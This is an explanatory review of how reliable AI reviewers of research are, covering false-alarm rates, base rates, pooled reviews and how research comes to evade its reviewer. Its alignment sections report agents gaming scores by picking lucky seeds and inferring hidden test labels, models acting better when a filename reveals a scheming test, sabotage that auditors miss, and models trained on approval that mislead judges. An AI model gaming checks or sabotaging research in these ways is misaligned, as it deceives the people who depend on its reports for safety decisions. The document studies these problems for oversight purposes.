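Tests of reviewers often use a base rate of 50%, which makes flags look more trustworthy than they would be in practice. When Luo and colleagues gave their reviewer logs and code, 72% of the projects it flagged were flawed, in a test where half of all projects were flawed. If 5% of projects were flawed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 12% of the flagged projects would be flawed.

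Nobody knows the base rate for most statistical flaws, but Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich estimates one for errors in mathematics in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). A central claim needed reworking in 5.95% of 656 preprints from before August 2026, but in only 1.46% of 137 from August and September. Gehrunger says that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. That may explain part of the fall, although the later figure rests on only two papers. If authors do fix more errors before submission, a journal's own flags will be wrong more often. For a reviewer that catches 75% of flawed papers and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, a fall of this size would cut the share of flagged papers that are flawed from 19% to 5%.

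### Showing that false alarms are rare

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) applied the same reasoning to medical physics, where colleagues check one another's radiation dose calculations and real errors are rare. In October 2026, 12 models checked calculations, half of which contained a planted error. Five, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the errors and flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations.

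Even with rates this good, if only 1% of calculations were wrong, about 80% of Opus 5.5's alarms would be false when it saw only a colleague's final result. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct results, but a model that wrongly flags 2% of correct results would also raise none about 5% of the time. If 1% of calculations were wrong, only a third of that model's alarms would be right. Nusrat's cautious lower limits for the share of alarms that would be right range from 10% to 28% across the five models.

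As a rule of thumb, if a reviewer flags none of *n* sound items, its false-alarm rate is probably below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sound items, far more than most tests include.

False alarms can also introduce errors. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given only the final results, it raised 16 false alarms, each with a wrong "corrected" value. Including the colleague's working reduced false alarms for some models. The small open model gpt-oss-20b flagged 38.7% of correct results without the working and 5.3% with it, but it missed more of the planted errors with the working.

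### Flags on papers without planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues gave each reviewer 15 papers per field with no planted errors. A language model extracted the clear objections from each review, and panels of models or programs judged whether each one was a real issue, ambiguous or clearly false.

In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of flags were clearly false for every system except two small open models trained for reviewing. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of the other nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the remaining three, which were single models with the long structured prompt. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the frontier systems, 30% of mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

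Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, did well, with 2.8% false flags in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. But the researchers used Skepthical's mathematics module to judge every system's mathematics flags, which may have favoured it.

These percentages are false-flag shares, and they can rise when a reviewer makes fewer mistakes. GPT-5.5's results on the 15 machine learning papers are an example:

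| Prompt | Flags | Clearly false | False-flag share | False flags per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 131 | 12 | 9% | 0.8 |
| Long and structured | 69 | 9 | 13% | 0.6 |

With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 made fewer false flags but also far fewer correct ones, so a larger share of its flags were false. A reviewer could lower this share without making fewer false flags, by adding correct comments about typos.

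If the 12 false flags from the one-sentence prompt fell at random among the 15 papers, about 56% of the papers would receive at least one. A reviewer could therefore wrongly criticise more than half of the papers it reads even if 91% of its flags are correct. The last two columns don't show the share of papers that receive a false flag.

A model can find a real flaw in a paper that has no planted errors. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), eight models reviewed changes to scientific code. GPT-5.6-Sol caught the most planted defects, 46 of 47, but also rejected 40 of the 69 changes that had none. Most of the GPT models' objections to those changes were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests, but the researchers did not consider these weaknesses reasons to reject the changes. Each false rejection used up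 one of five allowed submissions.

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 published papers from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. Publication does not prove that a paper is sound, so some of these verdicts may be right. But the verdicts depended heavily on the model, since one recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers and another for all of them. Harsh reviews also did not guarantee detection. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each paper, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the planted flaws.

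### Lenient and strict reviewers

A reviewer can find more flaws simply by objecting more often. The most relevant figures for statistics come from *The replication trap* (Chelate and Heuer, 2026), which Dong summarizes in one sentence. Reviewer models, which Dong does not name, almost always detected flaws planted in statistical workflows, but they also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. If 5% of scripts were flawed, only 10% to 24% of the flagged scripts would be flawed, even with perfect detection.

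Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested how much the prompt affects models' judgments of soundness. They turned 1,099 submissions to a machine learning conference into research proposals without results, and labelled each proposal sound or unsound according to the conference reviewers' scores. Twelve models then judged the proposals with an ordinary prompt and with a strict one that told them to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong.

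Ho and colleagues call it a "false positive" when a model approves an unsound proposal, which is a miss rather than a false alarm when the task is detecting flaws. The table therefore gives their results as detection rates for unsound proposals and false-alarm rates for sound ones.

| Model | Ordinary prompt: detection | Ordinary prompt: false alarms | Strict prompt: detection | Strict prompt: false alarms |
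|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 2.8% | 72.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 5.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 25.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 8.2% | 80.1% | 63.8% |

The strict prompt tripled average detection but raised false alarms almost eightfold. If 5% of proposals were unsound, the average rates imply that the share of flagged proposals that are unsound would fall from 14% to 6%. GPT-5.4 detected every unsound proposal only because it rejected all proposals. Opus 4.6 did get better at distinguishing sound proposals from unsound ones, as the gap between its detection and false-alarm rates grew from 25 to 39 percentage points.

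The labels are imperfect because the conference reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results. Machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the proposal alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

A single sentence of instruction can also raise both detection and false alarms. When Dong told a model that was checking general programs to look for what the visible tests did not cover, detection of faulty programs rose by 31 percentage points and flags on correct programs rose by 21.

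A model can detect more errors without raising more objections. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found five more planted errors with high reasoning effort than without it, and made 512 comments instead of 704. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but a paper's author would at least have fewer comments to read.

### The price of pooling

Several reviewers together find more flaws than one, but they also raise more false alarms. If five independent reviewers each flag 10% of sound papers, the chance that at least one of them flags a given sound paper is:

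1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The calculation is the same as for p-hacking, with reviewers in place of statistical tests. Dong measured the cost on code, where a program counted as correct if it passed tests that the reviewers could not see:

| Code and reviewers | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific, one reading by GPT-5.6-Terra | 61.7% | 19.8% | 3.1 |
| Scientific, eight readings by GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |
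| General, eight readings by GPT-5.6-Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| General, 20 readings by three model families | 48.2% | 36.0% | 1.3 |

In both kinds of code, extra readings found more faults but made each flag weaker evidence of a fault. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 raises the odds that a program is faulty by only 30%.

Pooling reviews produces fewer false alarms if a paper needs several flags before anyone acts. If five independent reviewers each catch 75% of flaws and flag 10% of sound papers, requiring at least three flags would catch 90% of flaws and flag about 1% of sound papers. Real reviewers would do worse because they tend to miss the same flaws, and they may well raise the same false alarms.

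The reviewers also have to judge separately. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an auditor model reviewed work that had passed through a chain of agents. It was told that there might be no defect and that reporting none was a correct answer. In chains of Claude models where the work was sound but an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor still blamed an agent 62.6% of the time, compared with only 40.4% when there was a real defect. A second model that has seen the first one's accusation may just repeat it, so its agreement is weak confirmation.

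### How users rate the comments

Nguyen and colleagues also ran OpenAIReview as a public website for thirteen weeks, using Claude Opus 4.6. It produced 27,587 comments on 1,100 papers, or about 20 per review. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, or 1.44 likes per dislike.

That ratio is not an estimate of how many comments were correct. Users voted on only 2.5% of them, and they may have voted mostly on comments that were especially useful or annoying. A language model sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason:

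| Likely reason for the dislike | Comments |
|---|---|
| The comment was wrong | 109 |
| Correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 |
| Correct but trivial | 49 |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 |
| Error in reading the file | 18 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Wrong comments accounted for the largest share of the dislikes, but only 39%. Trivial comments and unreasonable requests together made up almost as many, so a reviewer can waste an author's time even when it is right.

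Human reviewers also waste authors' time. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But a review that is better overall can still contain a false accusation, so measuring overall quality doesn't replace measuring the false-alarm rate.

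### Making flags easier to check

False alarms do less harm if people can dismiss them quickly. A flag such as "the analysis may be p-hacked" could take days to investigate. A flag that identifies two conflicting passages, as RegCheck's does for the switched outcome in the diabetes example, takes about a minute to check.

If a claim is specific enough, a program can check it first. Liu and Yang required GPT-6 Astra to write its reports in a fixed format, which let a program check them. They also asked it for unexpected relationships between patients' characteristics and outcomes. In the prediction models without planted flaws, it listed 601. Only 11% of these held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. Among the relationships that also passed a simple check on the original training data, 33% held in the later patients, so most still failed.

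Suppose recomputation were added to the first example, and that it confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, with mistakes unrelated to the reviewer's. About 68 of the 75 flawed papers and 38 of the 380 sound ones would stay flagged, so 64% of the flagged papers would be flawed instead of 16%. Dong's auditing system labels a model's finding as "raised" and a program's finding as "verified", so readers can see which flags still need checking.

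Programs can be wrong too. For example, statcheck is wrong about some corrected p-values. Schmidt argues that nobody should judge a paper's statistics by statcheck's output without also reading the methods.

Ranking flags by severity helps people decide what to check first. OpenAIReview gave weaker conference papers more major and moderate comments, while the number of minor comments was a poor indicator of a paper's quality. But a model's own severity ratings can be useless. When Dong counted only the problems that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated serious enough to block a program, the model flagged 3.3% of correct programs and 3.6% of faulty ones. A ranked list also has a top item even when the paper is sound, so the instructions should let the reviewer report that it found nothing serious.

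A person should confirm any flag that could lead to a rejection or an accusation. In the example, people would have to check 455 papers without recomputation and 106 with it. The checker should not be the paper's author, since authors probably dismissed many of the 63 correct comments that OpenAIReview's users disliked. But an author revising a draft can put up with five wrong flags for every right one, because ignoring a wrong flag takes only a few minutes.

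## What unreliable review means for automated alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Several AI companies plan to have research agents do much of it. A flaw that reviewers miss could do more harm in this field than in most others, because a company might rely on the flawed study when deciding whether a new AI system is safe to use.

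### The plan

Leike's *Alignment MVP* (2022) describes an early version of the plan. Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, argued that people may not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could instead build a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to help align more capable ones. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try more ideas in parallel.

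The plan to automate alignment research depends on whether people can recognise good research. Leike argues that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one, and wonders what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. He adds that if people can't tell whether an alignment proposal is good, even with help from AI, they will have the same trouble with human proposals.

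In 2023, OpenAI formed a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to pursue the plan. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's goal as a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher that would help solve the rest of the problem within four years. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* reports that similar plans are central to the safety strategies of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also lists independent versions by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research.

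Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Some projects only have to raise a number, such as a score on an honesty test. In empirical alignment research, as in biology, results need interpretation, but further experiments can test that interpretation. Conceptual research includes working out which dangers to look for and making the case that a system is safe. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and their record of reaching agreement that way is much weaker.

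Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical research and more worried about conceptual research. He proposes automating empirical research first, then using automated empirical research to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

### Progress in 2026

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and notes that such a system could also do alignment research. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. People still decided which results to pursue, and had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

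In October, agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without intervention, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Anthropic has published two experiments on alignment research itself. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

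gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student scores 75% with the teacher's labels but could reach 80% with correct labels, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

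The 0.97 comes from one dataset, and the agents could submit answers for scoring without limit. Some agents trained models with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others inferred some of the hidden test labels from changes in their scores. The best method carried over to new datasets in mathematics and coding. But when the researchers tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within the margin of error.

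In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents' top-ranked method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems where the comparison was possible. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

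The same study includes a first attempt to have one model align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

### How errors could go undetected

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if no agent means any harm. They assume that the agents are capable of useful research and are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). Their argument has four steps.

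Before a company deploys a new agent, it needs an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming. Current agents help produce the evidence for this assessment through their alignment research. If the new agent passes, it helps assess its own successor, and people do a smaller share of the research each time.

An early mistake can affect every later assessment. Even if mistakes were independent, a 5% chance of wrongly clearing an agent at each assessment would give about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one such mistake in ten generations.

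Nobody can measure alignment directly. A company can't give an AI system the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what a good result on a proxy implies about the behaviour that matters.

Third, this judgement has no clear criteria for success. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "fuzzy", in contrast to crisp tasks like proving a theorem. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture even though they can't fully specify what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, so that asking more people or training a model on their approval reproduces the mistake. Two such tasks are deciding how much a proxy reveals about alignment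 and combining many studies into one assessment.

The usual way of correcting such mistakes may be too slow. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. That mistake could last for decades without doing much harm, but if a safety assessment is too optimistic, a company may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

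Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is. Their argument is strongest for the conceptual work Carlsmith worries about. It applies less to the two Anthropic experiments, where people chose the problem and a program or model scored the results. But Wen and colleagues conclude from their own success that the bottleneck is moving from running experiments to designing evaluations, which is one of the tasks people find hard to judge.

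### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from agents. The first is that agents may make errors no human would think to look for. For example, a research agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested has access to the filename, which reveals the test's purpose, it may behave better than usual. The experiment could be otherwise sound, and the paper would probably not mention the file.

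Once someone has thought of this error, a reviewer with the code can easily check for it by renaming the file and running the test again. Clues that nobody has thought of are harder to find. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle features of style, so they might also infer a test's purpose from wording that looks ordinary to a person.

Developers also train models on human approval, which tends to leave the errors that human judges don't notice. Agents produce more research than people do, and reviewers under pressure to get through it will miss more errors. In the future, agents may rely on concepts that people can't follow. That does not seem to be a problem yet, since Wen and colleagues report that they could still understand their agents' methods and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

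Agents may eventually design measures of alignment as well as methods for improving it. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that used it.

### A sound study of the wrong thing

An invented example shows which of these errors statistical review can catch. A research agent is trying to make a chatbot more honest. The chatbot gives honest answers to 70% of test questions. The agent trains 20 versions with a new method that has no effect, and tests each on its own random set of 500 questions. The best version will typically score about 74% by luck alone, and the agent reports a gain of four points. It also compares the method only with the original chatbot, although adding "answer honestly" to the prompt would have raised the score to 78%. A reviewer with the logs could find the other 19 versions and ask for a new test of the reported one, which would probably give a score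 of about 70%. A reviewer who knows the field could also ask for a comparison with the simple prompt.

The agent then develops a second method and tests it properly, with a single planned run, new questions, and a comparison with the best alternative. In the test, the chatbot now gives honest answers 90% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 93%. But it has learned to be honest only when a question looks like a test. In ordinary conversations, its rate of honest answers is still 70%.

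A reviewer could rerun the code and check every number without finding a mistake, because there isn't one. The error is in the step from the test to the claim:

error in the claim = sampling error + (honesty on the test − honesty in ordinary use)

Statistical review deals with the first term. Using 50,000 questions instead of 500 would shrink the interval to about 89.7% to 90.3%, but the second term would still be 20 points, so people would only become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

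| Problem | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Test questions appear in the training data | A comparison of the two sets |
| The agent reports the best of 20 versions | The logs, or a new test of the reported version |
| The agent compares its method with a weak alternative | A test of the best simple alternative |
| A file name reveals the purpose of the test | A new run with a neutral name |
| The chatbot is honest only on tests | A measure of honesty in ordinary use, which may not exist |

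A reviewer can sometimes tell from a description that a measure does not fit the claim. Ebadian and colleagues planted such mismatches, among other flaws, in experiment proposals. In the honesty example, however, the description gives no sign of a problem because it leaves out how the chatbot behaves when nobody is testing it.

The Anthropic experiments contain real examples of both kinds of problem. Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that significantly lowered a model's score on a test of general ability. All ten reported methods passed, yet all ten lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Because that test had only 200 prompts, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Chen and colleagues disclose this and say the check can only rule out a collapse.

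A statistical reviewer could also look at the ten results together. If the methods had no effect on instruction following and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 cases. The results are not fully independent, because some of the ten problems used the same model, but the pattern suggests that the methods do make instruction following worse and that the separate tests were too small to establish this.

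Wen and colleagues found that some agents raised their scores without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher. In the mathematics data, agents discovered that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In the coding data, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and favoured the more accurate groups. These shortcuts also worked on the researchers' harder test questions, which came from a different distribution, so a standard check for overfitting did not expose them.

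A method that does well on several different measures is less likely to be exploiting a quirk of one test. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's score on a single benchmark, the result did not generalise, so the main experiment used three to five benchmarks per problem. It also included a hidden benchmark and conversations in which another model tried to provoke misbehaviour. However, Chen and colleagues describe all of these tests as proxies for how a model would behave in real use.

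### When studies share a blind spot

A company would not base a safety assessment on one study. If many studies use different methods and reach the same conclusion, it seems unlikely that all of them are wrong. How unlikely depends on whether they could be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose each of ten studies has a 25% chance of containing a serious flaw that review misses. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten studies are flawed is:

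0.25^10 ≈ 0.00000095, or about one in a million

If a single shared blind spot causes the flaw, all ten studies are flawed together 25% of the time. An audit of individual studies would estimate the same 25% error rate if the flaws were independent, so that rate alone can't show how much evidence the ten studies provide together.

Real studies will fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that every study is flawed. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a blind spot that ruins all ten studies, and the rest of each study's 25% risk is independent. The chance that all ten are flawed is then about 5%, roughly 50,000 times what it would be if the flaws were independent.

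The same numbers show how an assessment becomes overconfident. Suppose a company starts with a 10% suspicion that its new agent is scheming. An agent that isn't scheming would pass every study, while a scheming one would pass a study only if the study were flawed. After ten passes, Bayes' rule gives:

| How the flaws arise | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| Independently | About 1 in 9 million |
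| From one shared blind spot | 2.7% |

Ten studies with the same blind spot provide no more evidence than one, so having agents run another hundred would not change the 2.7% figure.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how language models come to behave as they do. Each paper's stated uncertainty might be correct, but if the theory is wrong, all ten conclusions could be wrong. Research agents may share such assumptions more often than human teams because the agents have the same weights and training data. Reviewer models can share these assumptions too. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating. Even different models tend to miss the same planted errors.

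Some connections between studies are easy to see, such as a shared measuring technique. Others may appear only when conditions change. For example, many studies might correctly assume that current models cannot deliberately influence their own training. If the next model can, all of those studies become unreliable at once.

Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems sometimes model such connections as a network of probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers could do the same. This works only for connections that someone has identified. Relying on a few key studies would simplify the network, but if an agent chooses those studies, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement of what matters.

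### Possible remedies

One response is to automate only the work that people can check. Chen and colleagues argue that their project avoids much of the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because it uses an objective benchmark rather than fallible human judgment to test whether a method works. That is a good reason to trust agents with well-understood problems, but people must still decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues also say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

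Companies can also measure how often their reviewers miss flaws and include the result in the safety assessment. Suppose 20% of studies have a serious flaw, and a reviewer catches 70% of flawed studies and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Of 100 studies, it would pass 6 flawed ones and 72 sound ones:

share of passed studies that are flawed = 6 / (6 + 72) ≈ 8%

A clean review would therefore lower the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 8%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. To measure such rates for alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team hide errors in a set of papers while another tries to find them with agents' help. They also suggest testing agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the right answer is known.

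Deliberate sabotage appears to be harder to detect. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in November that human auditors with AI assistance did not reliably beat chance at telling sabotaged projects from sound ones. These auditors fully identified only 17% of the sabotage, compared with 32% for Claude Fable 5.1.

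People can spot-check a random sample of the agents' work. If 5% of studies are flawed, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one flawed study. If the checker recognises only half of the flaws, the chance of finding one falls to 78%, and if the checker shares the agents' blind spot, it falls to zero. A flaw that affects every study is the easiest to find for a checker who knows what to look for, because every study in the sample contains it. It therefore makes sense to choose checkers with different backgrounds and let them question the assumptions as well as the calculations.

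Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. For example, a program might divide a difficult question into smaller ones, or two models might argue opposite sides while a person decides between them. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of people without training in physics could evaluate new work in string theory this way, even if the task were split into very small parts. But researchers can test how far such methods go by asking physicists from other fields to use AI to reproduce string theory results that the AI has not seen, then comparing their answers with the published ones.

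Bowkis and colleagues see two further obstacles. Some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The answers will also be probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method combines them well. Dividing a safety assessment into ten questions doesn't help much if whoever combines the answers treats them as independent.

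The last remedy is to train agents on tasks people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. Carlsmith suggests studying this in stages. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success would be some evidence that the model can also handle the third.

The strength of that evidence depends on whether the hard task needs the same skill as the easy one. Bowkis and colleagues consider an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. Its predictions can become very accurate even if the tests are poor measures of honesty. In the invented example, such an agent would correctly predict that the chatbot will score 90%, and its training would not penalise it for concluding that the chatbot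 is honest.

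## How research can come to evade its reviewer

Experimenters usually measure a reviewer's error rates on papers that nobody has tailored to it. In practice, authors and agents change their work in response to the reviewer's verdicts, so it misses a growing share of the flaws that remain.

Research can come to evade its reviewer when people select the drafts that pass, revise drafts until the reviewer stops finding mistakes, or train the model that writes the drafts on the reviewer's scores. None of this requires intent to deceive. An author who sincerely corrects every mistake the reviewer points out will still leave in the ones it missed.

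### One reviewer and 1,000 drafts

Suppose research agents write 1,000 drafts, and 300 of them have a serious statistical flaw. A reviewer model catches 75% of the flawed drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones:

flawed drafts that pass = 300 × 0.25 = 75

sound drafts that pass = 700 × 0.90 = 630

flawed share of the papers that pass = 75 / 705 ≈ 10.6%

Review has cut the flawed share from 30% to 10.6%. If the reviewer's misses come from fixed blind spots, a second reading will find none of the remaining 75 flaws. What happens to the rejected drafts then matters as much as the detection rate:

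| What happens to the drafts | Papers that pass | Flawed papers among them |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| Authors discard rejected drafts | 705 | 75 (10.6%) |
| Revision repairs every flaw the reviewer catches | 1,000 | 75 (7.5%) |
| Revision removes the complaints but not the flaws | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| Training moves every flaw into a blind spot | 930 | 300 (32%) |

Revision can give the best result in the table or make the review worthless. It must repair more than about 86% of the flaws the reviewer catches to leave a smaller share of flawed papers than discarding the drafts would. Training can be worse than no review when the reviewer no longer rejects any flawed drafts but still rejects 70 sound ones.

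### Selecting drafts that pass

Selection becomes more dangerous when an author can try repeatedly, because the author can then p-hack using the reviewer's verdict in place of the p-value. Suppose a team's hypothesis is false, so any draft that supports it is flawed. If the team writes ten such drafts, each with a different analysis and an independent 25% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%.

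Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect on 120 programming problems. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them without running them. When Zhou took one program per problem, the model approved about 47% of them, and 27% passed hidden tests. When the model picked the one it judged best of the 16, it approved about 88% of its picks, but only 29% passed.

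Something similar happened earlier with whole papers. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) built one model to write machine learning papers and another to simulate a panel of reviewers. Picking the best of 100 drafts raised the average simulated score from 5.36 to 7.02, well above the 5.69 that the simulated panel gave to accepted conference papers. Three human experts gave papers selected this way an average of 4.8, while submissions to a leading conference averaged about 5.5. The experts did not score unselected drafts, so selection may have improved the papers a little, but the simulated panel clearly overrated them.

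### Revising until the complaints stop

A reviewer might object that a study excluded participants over 62 without giving a reason. The research agent could rerun the analysis with everyone included or add a sentence giving a reason. Either may satisfy the reviewer, but the sentence is quicker to write and leaves the result unchanged. If the agent's only feedback is whether the reviewer drops the objection, that feedback doesn't favor the new analysis.

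The most encouraging evidence on revision comes from *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent revised 30 conference submissions, 25 of them previously rejected, over five rounds each. The agent could change the code and run new experiments as well as edit the text. A reviewer model read each new version without seeing earlier drafts or scores, and its comments guided the next round. A different system, Stanford Reviewer, also scored the versions, but the agent never saw its output.

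| Measure | Guiding reviewer | Stanford Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the originals | 5.37 | 5.50 |
| Average score of the best revisions | 6.53 | 6.15 |
| Originals scoring at least 6 | 12 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Best revisions scoring at least 6 | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved, which is plausible because the agent could add missing experiments, and it improved the papers much less when it worked from a fixed prompt without reviews. But the guiding reviewer's average score rose by 1.16 points and the other reviewer's by only 0.65, so part of the gain may be specific to the guiding reviewer. Taking the best of several noisy scores also inflates both gains. The study measured quality by reviewer scores and did not count statistical flaws, so it can't show whether these papers are closer to the third or fourth row of the first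 table.

*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how a revision can improve a paper's score without fixing the underlying problem. The researchers measured six weaknesses in the organisation and argument of 390 AI-generated papers, such as repeated sentences and tables that no other section mentions. When they told a model what they were measuring and asked it to revise, it deleted a repeated sentence along with the four citations in that passage. It also filled one conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures, though most of these references supported no particular claim. Both edits lowered the measured weakness.

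A better version of the system had another model check every edit against the original paper, the experiment's outputs and the code, and undo any edit these sources did not support. Without this check, the papers' scores came closer to those of human-written papers, but 23% of revision rounds broke rules meant to protect the content, compared with none when the check was used. The six measures don't include p-hacking or data leakage, but the same method could apply to a revised statistical claim.

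According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an agent that revises its work using feedback from a judge in its own model family can make the work look better to the judge without improving the result, unless outside evidence interrupts the cycle of feedback and revision.

### Training on the reviewer's scores

Training changes the model that writes the papers, so the effect carries over to papers the reviewer has never seen. The best-known early evidence concerns human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on signals designed to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. Training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1% on one set of reading questions,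 and the share of wrong programs from 29.6% to 47.9%. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed signal caused the increase.

Newer studies find the same problem with AI judges. In Zhou's main experiment, a model answered primary-school maths questions, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the ones it accepted. Zhou limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou trained the model with the answer key instead, approval did not become inflated.

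The difference between the approval rate and the true success rate has a simple formula:

gap = share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted − share right × share of right answers rejected

In the 1,000-draft example, the gap is 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.10, or half a percentage point. A manager who knew that 70% of drafts were sound and saw 70.5% pass might think the reviewer was nearly perfect, although it had passed 75 flawed drafts and rejected 70 sound ones.

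The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so training can widen it most when the writer is often wrong. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it answered about 84% of questions correctly before training, and the gap after training was about 9 points instead of 74. Research agents working on hard problems may be closer to the low-accuracy case.

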